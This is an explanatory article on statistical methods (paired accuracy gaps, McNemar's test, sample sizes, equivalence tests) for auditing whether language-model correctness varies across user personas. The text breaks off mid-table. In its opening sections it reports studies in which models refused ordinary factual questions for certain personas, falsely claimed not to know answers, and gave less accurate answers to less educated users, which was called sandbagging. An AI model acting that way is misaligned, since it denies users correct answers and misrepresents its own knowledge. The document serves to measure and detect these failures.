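# Statistical testing of whether language model correctness is invariant across user personas

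## What it means for correctness not to depend on the user

A large language model can answer a factual question correctly for one user but not for another, depending on stated or inferred information about the user. Researchers test for this by putting identical questions to a model under several simulated user profiles and comparing how often it answers correctly. For example, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara asked Anthropic's Claude Opus which radioactive process nuclear power plants share with one type of nuclear bomb (*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, 2024). When a short biography presented the user as an Iranian with little formal education, the model replied that providing such information would be illegal and unethical. It answered correctly for all the other users in the experiment and when given no biography.

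A persona is a simulated profile of this kind. Correctness is invariant across personas if the model is equally likely to answer a given question correctly whichever persona is used.

### How a model learns who is asking

The simplest way to give a model a user's persona is a stated profile, a description in words. Poole-Dayan and colleagues placed a biography before each question. Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024), in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, used a line in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the conversation. There they told the model that it was a helpful assistant and that the user was, for example, a senior citizen.

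When a profile is implied, the model must infer the persona from dialect, spelling, names or earlier conversation. *Implicit Personalization in Language Models* (Jin, Heil et al., 2024) illustrates this with the question "What color is a football?" The spelling suggests an American, for whom a football is brown. Someone who writes "colour" more likely means the black and white ball. Stated and implied profiles often occur together. In one biography used by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, "Jimmy" from small-town Texas mentions his lack of schooling in markedly nonstandard English, so a drop in accuracy under that biography could come from the stated fact or the dialect.

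Commercial assistants also have memory. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how these systems store user attributes, preferences and prior context, then insert them into later prompts. The model receives this memory as text, so an entry recording that the user is a retired nurse works as a stated profile, and a retrieved old conversation works as an implied one. Users may not have such entries in mind when they ask a question, since providers often enable memory features by default (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026, *When Personalization Misleads*).

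The literature also uses "persona" for role-play, which is a different matter. The survey *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, from personalization, where it belongs to the user. "I am a schoolchild" changes only who the model is addressing, whereas "You are a schoolchild" changes who is supposed to be speaking, so a model that then gets an exam question wrong may be playing its part well.

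Models sometimes take the user's identity as their own, which Vijjini and colleagues call leakage. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) told a model that the user was an orthodontist and asked which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge. The model declined to answer, explaining that its own knowledge was focused on dentistry. The user still gets no answer, but the cause is confusion about identity rather than a judgment about what an orthodontist should be told.

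### Correct, incorrect and refused

Jin and colleagues define dependence on the user in causal terms. A user's background affects the response if, for some pair of backgrounds b₀ and b₁, setting the background to b₀ gives a different probability distribution over responses than setting it to b₁. Under that definition, using simpler vocabulary for a child counts as an effect. Akpinar and colleagues argue that a model may properly adapt phrasing and complexity to the user as long as the factual content stays the same, so an audit of correctness needs to compare only the grades that responses receive.

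Poole-Dayan and colleagues graded multiple-choice answers as correct if the model picked the right option, incorrect if it picked another, and refused if it picked none. Tests with free-form answers also need a category for non-answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, uses the label "not attempted", and *AA-Omniscience* (2025) applies the same label to a response that says more context is needed.

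How an auditor treats refusals changes what the test measures. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions persona A gets 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, while persona B gets 720 right answers, 180 wrong ones and 100 refusals. If refusals count as errors, accuracy is 80% for A and 72% for B. If the auditor excludes refusals, accuracy is 80% for both, since B gets 720 right answers out of 900. The share correct out of all questions measures how often a user gets the right answer, while the share correct out of attempted questions measures how reliable an answer is once the model gives one. *SimpleQA Verified* combines the two by taking their harmonic mean, which is convenient for ranking models but doesn't show which one changed.

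Excluding refusals can also bias the comparison, because the two personas are then scored on different questions. If the model declines the hardest questions for B, its accuracy for B on the rest goes up, even though B gets fewer answers. Akpinar and colleagues avoid this by counting refusals as errors. One of their models correctly named Greece as the country whose parliament is the Vouli, but when the user was a "skilled safecracker" it refused to assist with illegal activities, and they marked the response wrong. In a sample of 2,000 questions on which correctness differed with and without an unrelated persona, they found 868 in which the model claimed not to know something it had answered without the persona. A drop in accuracy may therefore involve few false statements, which is a reason to publish all three counts next to the headline figure.

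### Why equal accuracy is not enough

Now suppose an auditor puts 1,000 questions to a model, once under persona A and once under persona B, with refusals counting as errors.

| | Right under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under A | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Wrong under A | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The accuracy gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the shares of questions a model answers correctly for two personas. If the model answers the same 1,000 questions for personas A and B, and gets 50 right only for A and another 50 right only for B, the gap is (50 − 50) / 1,000, or zero. We call a gap of zero average invariance. A flip is a question answered correctly for one persona but not the other, so the flip rate in this example is (50 + 50) / 1,000, or 10%. The gap cannot be larger than the flip rate, and 100 flips could produce any gap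 from zero to 10 points, depending on how they divide between the personas. It also matters which questions flip. If the 50 answered correctly only for A concern medicines and the 50 answered correctly only for B concern films, B gets fewer correct answers about medicines even though the totals are equal.

Question-level invariance, the stricter standard, requires that for every question, the chance of a correct answer be the same under every persona. The definition refers to a chance because models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Question-level invariance implies average invariance, apart from sampling noise, but the reverse does not hold.

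The table alone cannot show whether the model meets this standard. One model might always get 800 of the questions right and have an even chance on the other 200, whichever persona asks. Of those 200, we expect about 50 to be right for both personas, 50 only for A, 50 only for B, and 50 for neither. These counts match the table above, although the persona has no effect. A second model might never vary between runs but have 100 questions where correctness depends on the persona, and produce the same table. To distinguish the two, the auditor has to ask each question several times under each persona and count how often correctness changes between runs under the same persona.

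Sun and colleagues define their measure on the model's most probable answer, which removes this randomness. However, they count only the questions that the model answers correctly without the user's history and incorrectly with it. If A is the condition without history, the table contains 50 such questions, or 5%. The measure excludes the 50 questions that the model answers correctly only with the history.

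Changes in individual answers that leave average accuracy nearly the same are well documented outside persona research. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) compared models with their compressed versions. Accuracy differed by no more than about 2 points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. The switches nearly cancelled out, although a random disturbance should ruin more answers than it repairs. Dutta and colleagues' explanation is that a model's wrong answers tend to be close calls between its top two options, so they change more easily. In one version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the correct answers changed, compared with 13.2% of the incorrect ones.

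Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, come closer to testing personas because they changed the prompt and kept the model fixed. They placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless pseudo-words before benchmark questions, sampled 20 answers to each question with this padding and 20 without, and subtracted the amount of change that resampling alone would produce. For GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, average accuracy changed by 0.0 points, but the average absolute change per question was 4.3 points, and the worst-affected tenth of questions lost 19.7 points. GPT-5.5 was steadier. Its average accuracy rose by 0.3 points, the average absolute change per question was 2.4 points, and the worst-affected tenth lost 10.0 points. Because pseudo-words are not personas, these results show only that a recent model's average accuracy can stay nearly the same while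 its accuracy on individual questions changes. The changes on MMLU-Pro were uncorrelated between models, which suggests that an auditor cannot identify and remove fragile questions beforehand.

### When the right answer does depend on the user

Some questions have different right answers for different people. The safe dose of a painkiller is different for a ten-year-old and her father, and the notice an employer must give depends on which country's law applies. If a model gives the same answer to two users whose right answers differ, it is wrong for at least one of them.

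Existing test sets contain such questions. Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, estimate that roughly 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used set of information-seeking questions, have answers that depend on when or where someone asks. The answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 in the United States and 1996 in Nigeria. The figure overstates the problem for persona audits, because it includes questions whose answers depend only on the date, which is the same for all users at any given moment.

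The correct answer can depend on the user's personal characteristics as well as their location. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) collected cases in which a model should distinguish between groups. For example, the compulsory US draft applies to men but not women, and a shop that bans headwear may turn away someone in a baseball cap but has to make reasonable accommodation for a hijab. Their questions are about people named in the text, but putting one in the first person ("can my employer make me take this off?") makes its answer depend on the user. They also found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks for language models were based on the assumption that differences between groups should not affect the output.

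An audit can favor the worse model if its answer key doesn't account for correct answers that depend on the user. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have answers that vary by country, and the key holds only the American ones. A model that correctly adapts all 30 answers for a Nigerian user will score 3 percentage points lower for Nigerians than for Americans, while a model that ignores the user's country will show no gap.

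One remedy is to remove these questions. Akpinar and colleagues ran two automatic classifiers on every candidate question and kept only those that both labelled objective. This removed 0.7% of their sample from SimpleQA (short factual questions) and 19.1% from PubMedQA (biomedical research questions). But filtering out subjective questions can miss objective ones whose correct answer depends on the user. The notice period in French employment law, for example, is objective but differs from that in a neighbouring country. Removal also narrows what the audit can establish, because it excludes parts of law and medicine where a wrong answer does the most damage.

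The alternative is a separate answer key for each persona. Zhang and Choi store their data this way, as a question, a context and the answer that is right in that context. An auditor can then test whether users are equally likely to get the answer that is right for them, and the gap and the flip rate keep their meaning. Sun and colleagues score the two kinds of question separately in PFQABench, a set of 1,000 examples. Half of the questions require the user's history, and half are factual, with answers that should not vary with that history.

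### The origin of the test

The test goes back to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez and colleagues. They gave models biographies of "very educated" or "very uneducated" users, then asked questions from *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark by Lin, Hilton and Evans. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, and models' false answers to them often echo popular misconceptions. Perez and colleagues found that models endorsed misconceptions or gave incorrect information when the user appeared to be less educated, and called the effect sandbagging. Poole-Dayan and colleagues later used an adaptation of one of these biographies, which describes a world-renowned neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate.

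The term "sandbagging" implies intent, which a comparison of accuracy does not measure. Vijjini and colleagues describe it as models intentionally giving answers they know to be wrong when the user is unlikely to notice. If a model reliably answers a question correctly for the educated user but not for the uneducated one, that is good evidence that it can produce the right answer, but not that it gets the question wrong on purpose.

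Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that one possible reason, alongside bias in the training data, is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that rate highly. Raters with little expertise in a topic probably prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, even when it is false. For this to produce different answers for different users, the model must also learn to recognise from the prompt which users are likely to hold the false belief. Training would then reward it for repeating the misconception to them and for telling the truth to others. The researchers did not test this explanation, and it doesn't account for the refusals they also observed. They suggest that those may occur because training discourages a model from answering people it might misinform.

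Poole-Dayan and colleagues also list what the original experiment by Perez and colleagues left out. Perez and colleagues varied only education and used a single dataset built around misconceptions. A gap on that dataset could reflect deference to a user's presumed beliefs and might not appear on ordinary exam questions. They evaluated no publicly available models, so outsiders could not repeat the test on the same systems. They also reported no baseline without a biography. If a model scores 80% for the educated user and 70% for the uneducated one, the second biography may have lowered accuracy or the first may have raised it, and telling which requires a run with no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues added that control, along with science exam questions, three public models, and biographies that varied English proficiency and country of origin. Less educated users still got less accurate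 answers, though the difference was not statistically significant for every model on every dataset.

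## How many questions it takes to detect an accuracy gap between two personas

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found accuracy gaps that were statistically significant for some models and datasets but not for others. When a gap misses significance, the persona may have no effect on accuracy, or the test may have had too few questions to detect one. An auditor can check in advance whether a test is large enough. In the simplest design, the number of questions needed depends on the size of the gap the auditor wants to detect and on how often the model answers a question correctly under one persona and incorrectly under the other.

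### Questions as a sample

Someone who tests a model on 1,000 questions usually wants to know how accurately it answers similar questions too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. Another draw would give a slightly different accuracy, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For accuracy p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a model that gets 90% of 1,000 questions right has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 90%, from 88.1% to 91.9%.

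The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls accuracy on the exact questions in a test "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across the wider population of questions "generalized accuracy". NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators state which one they are estimating, because a difference can be significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. Sometimes only the exact questions matter, as in the example of a driving test with public questions that Wang (2025) gives in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. The only uncertainty then comes from randomness in the model's answers, not from the choice of questions. Most persona audits make claims about medical or science questions in general, so they need the larger standard error that includes both sources of uncertainty.

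A significance test starts from the hypothesis that the true gap is zero and rejects it if the observed gap is larger than chance would usually produce. At the 5% level, the test gives a false positive in 5% of audits where no gap exists. Power is the probability that the test detects a gap of a given size when it exists, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%.

### Why both personas should get the same questions

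Suppose an auditor asks the model one set of questions under persona A and a different set under persona B. If the model scores lower under B, B's questions may have been harder. The variances of the two scores add, so at 90% accuracy with 1,000 questions per persona, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 1.34 percentage points.

If both personas get the same questions, the auditor can subtract the scores question by question. The difference is +1 when the model is right only for A, −1 when it is right only for B, and 0 otherwise. The average of these differences is the accuracy gap, g. Their squares are 1 for every flip and 0 for everything else, so the average square is the flip rate, d. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which makes the variance of a single difference d − g² and the variance of the measured gap

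(d − g²) / n.

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with 50 flips in each direction, d is 10% and g is zero. The standard error is then 1.0 point, and the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +2 points. With a flip rate of 5%, the standard error would be 0.71 points. Showing that the true gap is close to zero requires a separate procedure, an equivalence test.

Pairing helps because the model tends to miss the same questions under both personas. If correctness under A and B were independent, a model with 90% accuracy under both would flip on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of questions, and pairing would not reduce the number of questions needed. The further the real flip rate falls below 18%, the fewer questions a paired test needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reports that pairing reduced the number of questions needed in all 40 comparisons it examined between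 language models on a public leaderboard, by a median factor of 2.15. One model's results under two personas probably agree more often than two different models' results do, so the reduction should usually be larger in a persona audit.

A larger gap can also be weaker evidence than a smaller one. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about long videos, one technique's 3.0-point gain was stronger evidence than another's 3.5-point gain on the same number of questions, because the first technique changed far fewer answers.

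### McNemar's test

The standard error above gives an approximate test, while McNemar's test has an exact version that uses only the flips. If average accuracy is the same under both personas, each flip is equally likely to favor A or B, so the flips behave like fair coin tosses. With ten flips, the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 9 to 1 is 2.1%, and for 8 to 2 it is 10.9%. A split of ten flips must therefore be at least as lopsided as 9 to 1 to be significant at the 5% level.

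Questions with the same result under both personas don't affect this calculation. Nine flips in one direction and one in the other are equally strong evidence of some difference whether they come from 100 questions or 10,000. But the accuracy gap is 8 percentage points with 100 questions and only 0.08 with 10,000, so an auditor should always report the gap and its confidence interval next to the p-value.

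The exact test is conservative. With ten flips, no split gives a p-value of exactly 5%, so a test that nominally allows 5% false positives allows only 2.1% and loses power. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) favors a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For 8 to 2 it gives 6.5% instead of 10.9%. In simulations with 500 questions, where the large-sample formula predicted 80% power, Kotawala measured a median of 76% for the exact test and 79% for both the mid-p version and the usual approximation. The difference is small, but it can decide a borderline case. On the HellaSwag benchmark, a gap of 0.46 points between two models had a p-value of 0.049 by the approximation and 0.054 by the exact test.

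The exact test needs about 30 flips to detect a true 3-to-1 imbalance with 80% power, according to *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models. With only nine flips, the true imbalance has to be about 10 to 1 for the test to have the same power. At a flip rate of 10%, an auditor needs about 300 questions to collect 30 flips, and a 3-to-1 split at that rate means an accuracy gap of 5 percentage points.

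### Sample sizes

For a gap to be significant at the 5% level, the observed value has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. For that to happen in 80% of audits, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting g equal to 2.80 × √((d − g²)/n) and solving for n gives

n = 7.85 × (d − g²) / g².

Detecting a 1-point gap at a flip rate of 5% takes 7.85 × (0.05 − 0.0001) / 0.0001, or about 3,900 questions. The table gives rounded results for other cases and, for comparison, for an unpaired test at about 90% accuracy.

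| True gap | Paired, 5% of answers flip | Paired, 10% flip | Unpaired, questions per persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3,900 | 7,800 | 14,100 |
| 2 points | 970 | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 points | 430 | 860 | 1,600 |

The unpaired design also needs a separate set of questions for each persona, so detecting a 1-point gap would take 28,200 questions in total. In either design, detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many questions.

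When the size of the benchmark is fixed, the auditor can solve the formula for the minimum detectable gap. For the 817 questions of *TruthfulQA* at a flip rate of 10%, it is about 3.1 points. An audit on those questions would detect a true gap of 1 point only about 15% of the time. The observed gap has to reach about 2.2 points to be significant, so every audit that detected the 1-point gap would report it as more than twice its real size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) warned about this kind of exaggeration after finding that underpowered experiments were common in language-processing research.

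*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used McNemar's test on 766 to 2,500 pairs of inputs that differed in one attribute, and detected effects of 1.5 to 6.0 points. Some of the intervals were wide. One effect of 4.0 points, for the model QwQ-32B, had a 95% interval from 0.3 to 7.7, which is enough to conclude that an effect exists but not to estimate its size precisely.

Subsets of a benchmark have much less power to detect an accuracy gap than the whole. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark in twelve languages, has about 26 test items per language. If two systems disagree on a quarter of those items, the gap has to be 34 points for a test at the stricter 1% level to have 80% power, so *PolyRoute* does not rank systems by language. *Qistas* specifies before data collection that its analysis software will print an interval and the words "insufficient sample" for any subset with fewer than 25 pairs.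 A persona audit that reports medicine, law and history separately needs either a similar rule or enough questions in each subject.

The formula requires a flip rate, which the auditor doesn't know before the audit but can estimate roughly from a pilot. If 20 of 200 pilot questions flip, the 95% interval for the flip rate is about 6.6% to 14.9%, so detecting a 1-point gap could take anywhere from 5,200 to 11,700 questions. Planning for the upper end is safer than starting small and adding questions until the result becomes significant, because each additional look at the data is another chance of a false positive. Some methods remain valid however often the auditor looks, but Kotawala found that they needed about 2.15 times as many questions on one large benchmark. Testing many personas at once also increases the number of questions needed.

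Power calculators can also lead to the wrong sample size. Many assume two independent groups, and users may try to adapt the result to a paired design by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two sets of scores. In Kotawala's example, which compares 65% with 60% accuracy at a correlation of 0.30, the correct number was 1,028 questions, but this shortcut gave 515 with G*Power and R's pwr package. Those programs return the size of one group, while the variance of a difference includes the variance of both.

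### Several answers to each question

So far each question has had one answer per persona, and a flip could come either from the persona or from randomness in the model's output. Miller's sample-size formula separates the two. Let V be how much the persona's effect varies between questions, measured as the variance of the difference between the model's chances of answering correctly under A and under B. Let R be the variance that randomness adds to a single answer, averaged over the questions and summed over the two personas. If the auditor collects K answers to each question under each persona and averages them, then

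n = 7.85 × (V + R/K) / g².

With one answer per question, V + R equals d − g², so the formula is the same as before. More answers per question reduce the second term but not the first.

Miller illustrates the formula with two models rather than two personas. In the first example, the answers have no randomness, V is 1/9, and detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions. In the second, V is again 1/9, R is 1/3, and the test has 198 questions. Going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The value of 1/9 appears to be a mistake, because Miller assumes that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5, which gives 1/12. With that value, the first example needs 727 questions, and the detectable gap in the second falls from 12.9 to 6.8 points. Anyone planning a test with Miller's assumptions should use 1/12.

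How much repetition helps depends on how many of the flips come from randomness between runs rather than from the persona. The two models from the previous section produce the same table of 1,000 questions with 100 flips. One has an even chance of answering correctly on 200 questions, regardless of persona, so V is zero and R is 0.10. The other never varies between runs, but its correctness changes with the persona on 100 questions, so V is 0.10 and R is zero. With one answer per question, the minimum detectable gap is 2.8 points for both models. With ten, it drops to 0.9 points for the first and stays at 2.8 for the second.

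Real models seem closer to the first case, at least in comparisons between different models. Wang measured both kinds of variance across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, and found that randomness in the answers was usually the larger part. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired test. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. The benefit was greatest for closely related models. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the choice of questions produced only about a sixth as much standard error as randomness did. One model under two personas is also a closely related pair, so repeated answers should help a persona audit a great deal, though Wang did not test personas.

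With ten answers to each of 1,000 questions, the correct procedure is to average the answers to each question under each persona, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the standard error from the 1,000 differences. Treating the answers as 10,000 independent results can make the standard error too small. For the model that never varies between runs, the ten answers are copies of one result, so pooling them would shrink the standard error from 1.0 to 0.32 points. A test at the nominal 5% level would then report a gap more than half the time when none exists in the population. McNemar's test does not apply to the averages, because it requires each result to be either right or wrong, but a permutation test can replace it. The auditor randomly decides for each question whether to swap the two persona labels, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the shuffled gap is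 at least as large as the observed gap.

For a fixed number of model calls, asking new questions is at least as good as repeating old ones, because new questions reduce both V and R. Repeating questions is worthwhile when good questions are scarce or when the auditor wants to know which questions depend on the persona.

Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most probable next word, removes randomness without repeated sampling, but Miller advises against it unless the auditor wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose a model has a 51% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly under A and a 49% chance under B. At temperature zero it is always right for A and always wrong for B, so a 2-point gap on that question becomes a 100-point gap. The variance moves from R to V, where repeating the question no longer reduces it. Wang's measurements on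 CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, show the same shift. At a temperature of 0.8 most of the variance came from randomness in the answers, and at 0.2 most of it came from the questions, while the total stayed about the same. For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without writing out its reasoning, Miller suggests recording the probability it assigns to the correct option, which removes the randomness without changing the model's behavior.

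### Rerunning the identical prompt

The right baseline for the flip rate between personas is the flip rate between two runs of the identical prompt. A baseline from a reworded prompt also includes the effect of the wording, which may hide a real effect of the persona. A rerun is necessary even at temperature zero because *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, lists hardware among the sources of variation between runs.

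An auditor can start with the flip rate between A and B and subtract the average of two rerun rates, one from running A twice and one from running B twice. Apart from sampling noise, the result equals the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the model's chances of answering correctly under the two personas. This average is zero when question-level invariance holds and positive otherwise. The flip rate between personas therefore cannot, on average, be lower than the rerun rate, so an auditor can get a lower limit for d before writing any biographies.

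This measure squares the differences, so it detects large effects on a few questions much better than small effects on many. If a persona completely reverses the result on 20 questions out of 1,000, it adds 20 flips. If it changes the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points on 200 questions, up on half and down on the other half, it adds only two. Two extra flips would be undetectable in a single run of 1,000 questions, so an excess near zero doesn't rule out widespread small effects.

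*Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) used a rerun baseline in a persona audit of product recommendations rather than correct answers. It measured the overlap between two lists as the number of brands on both divided by the number on either. Overlap was 0.50 to 0.61 between reruns of the same prompt, but only 0.22 to 0.35 between lists for different personas. However, the first range came from 30 reruns and the persona comparison from ten. The fairer baseline is the overlap of 0.42 to 0.51 between lists for the same persona with ten runs. The persona effect is still clear against that baseline, but the first range makes it look larger than it is.

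Reruns can also test the statistical analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies its method to two samples from the same model, where the true effect is zero. An auditor can do the same with personas by labeling two runs of persona A as "A" and "B" and carrying out the full analysis. About 5% of such comparisons should be significant at the 5% level. If many more are, the analysis is finding gaps that don't exist, perhaps because it treats related results as independent.

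### Questions that come in groups

The formulas above assume that questions are independent draws, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage may get several answers wrong, so ten questions on one passage provide less information than ten questions on ten passages. Clustered standard errors account for the correlation between results in the same group. On DROP, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 given by the ordinary formula. Offsetting that increase would take about nine times as many passages of the same kind. On RACE-H, another reading test, clustering increased the standard error by only 10%.

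Those figures are for the accuracy of one model. In a paired comparison, the clustering that matters is in the differences between personas. If the model gets a passage wrong for both personas, the errors cancel out. But persona effects may well cluster by subject, for example if a model withholds information about nuclear physics from one type of user and answers everything else normally. Kotawala found clustering by subject when comparing models on the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. It was slight for most neighboring pairs in the top ten, but one pair had a 6.6-point gap that came largely from particular subjects. Accounting for this clustering raised the number of questions required for that pair from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

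Whether to apply such a correction depends on the claim. An auditor who wants to generalize to subjects outside the benchmark has a sample of 14 subjects, however many questions each one has. One interested only in those 14 can treat them as fixed. Reworded or translated versions of the same question always form a group.

The correction also needs a reasonable number of groups. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups, as *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out, and many test sets draw on only two to ten sources. That paper takes its estimate of the variation between sources from earlier results on other sources. For an audit with a limited budget, 500 questions from 100 passages are usually a better choice than 1,000 questions from ten.

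### When the benchmark is small

All the calculations with 1.96 and 0.84 rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that specialized benchmarks often have too few questions for this approximation. They simulated test results with a known true accuracy and counted how often the intervals contained it. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. On a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some intervals extended beyond 100%, and others had zero width because the model had made no errors. On small tests, intervals for paired and clustered data were also too narrow, as were those from the bootstrap, a common alternative that repeatedly resamples the observed data.

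In a persona audit, the normal approximation can be inaccurate even with many questions, because the test depends on the number of flips, the questions that only one persona gets right. Suppose 100 questions produce five flips, all in favor of A. The normal approximation gives a p-value of about 0.02, but the exact test gives 0.06, the probability that five fair coins all land on the same side. The exact test can't reach significance at the 5% level with fewer than six flips. With no flips, the approximate standard error is zero, which suggests certainty, although the true flip rate could still be as high as about 3%.

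For a single proportion, such as one persona's accuracy or the flip rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Clopper-Pearson interval is also valid but wider than necessary. For the difference between two sets of answers to the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian calculation that starts with a broad prior distribution over the two accuracies and their correlation, then narrows it using the data. This can give results such as "there is a 90% probability that accuracy is higher under A".

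The Bayesian method had an advantage in the main simulations because the data came from the same prior that the method used. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched priors and report that the Bayesian method generally still did no worse than the normal approximation. Their prior for paired data has a modest average correlation, about one third on the scale they use. That may suit comparisons between two different models, but one model's answers under two personas agree far more often, so an auditor would have good reason to choose a prior with a higher average correlation.

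Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but they decline to say how many questions are enough to make it safe. An audit needs about a thousand questions or more to detect a gap of 1 or 2 points, so its overall result is unlikely to depend on the choice of method. The choice matters most for small expert-written tests and for results broken down by subject.

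### Software and guidance in 2026

Several free Python packages carry out these calculations. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a library with McNemar's test, the paired permutation test and a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. The library switches to the exact form of McNemar's test when there are fewer than 25 flips. But its default power calculation assumes two independent samples, so it would greatly overestimate the number of questions needed for a paired persona audit. llm-power, which accompanies Kotawala's work, uses the paired variance, and bayes_evals implements the Bayesian intervals of Bowyer and colleagues.

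Official guidance is less specific. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advised evaluators to check statistical power and to balance the number of questions and repeated trials against their budget, but it gives no formula or minimum size. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) announced a draft of broader voluntary guidance, including a part on analyzing and reporting results. NIST's separate statistical report fits regression models that split score variation into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. These models can give narrower intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions.

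Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, cites a finding that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test. Arawjo also notes that AI companies often draw error bars of one standard error without labeling them, and these capture the true value only about 68% of the time. Readers can't run a paired test using only published averages. When Chandrahas reanalyzed a table of nine models' scores on the MMLU benchmark, only overall accuracies were public, so only the weaker unpaired test was possible. A persona audit avoids this problem if it publishes the result of every question under every persona, including the reruns.

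## Showing that a gap is small, and comparing many personas at once

The tests in the previous section can give evidence that a model's accuracy depends on the user, but a non-significant result is not evidence that accuracy is invariant. On the 817 questions of *TruthfulQA*, for example, the tests would usually miss a true gap of 1 percentage point. An auditor who took a non-significant result as proof of invariance would then pass the model, and could pass almost any model by asking fewer questions.

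The same misreading is common elsewhere. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", almost all of which relied on a nonsignificant result. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) explain in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* that standard tests cannot show that a difference is exactly zero, but can show that it is too small to matter.

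### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the gap is at least as large as some margin, and looks for evidence against it. The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests. With a margin of 1 point, the first tests the hypothesis that the model is at least 1 point more accurate for A, and the second tests the same hypothesis for B. If the auditor can reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the gap lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the observed gap, fits entirely between −1 and +1.

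In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with 50 flips in each direction, the observed gap was zero, with a standard error of 1.0 point. The 90% interval runs from −1.6 to +1.6 points, so the audit shows equivalence within 2 points but not within 1. At that flip rate, an audit needs at least about 2,700 questions to show equivalence within 1 point, even if the observed gap is zero.

For 80% power when the true gap is zero, the margin has to be 1.645 + 1.28, or 2.93, standard errors wide. The 1.28 takes the place of the 0.84 in the earlier formula because the test can fail on either side, which leaves each side only half of the 20% chance of failure. For a flip rate d and a margin m,

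n = 8.56 × d / m².

With a 1-point margin, this gives about 8,600 questions at a flip rate of 10% and 4,300 at 5%, roughly 9% more than it takes to detect a 1-point gap. These figures assume the true gap is zero. If it is half a point, the number needed at a flip rate of 10% rises to about 24,700.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on whoever claims invariance. A small audit that tests for a difference usually finds nothing significant, which looks like a pass. Because a small equivalence test usually fails to show equivalence, anyone who wants to claim invariance has a reason to test the model on more questions.

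Lakens recommends looking at both kinds of test together, which gives four possible outcomes. The examples below use a 1-point margin.

| Observed gap | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
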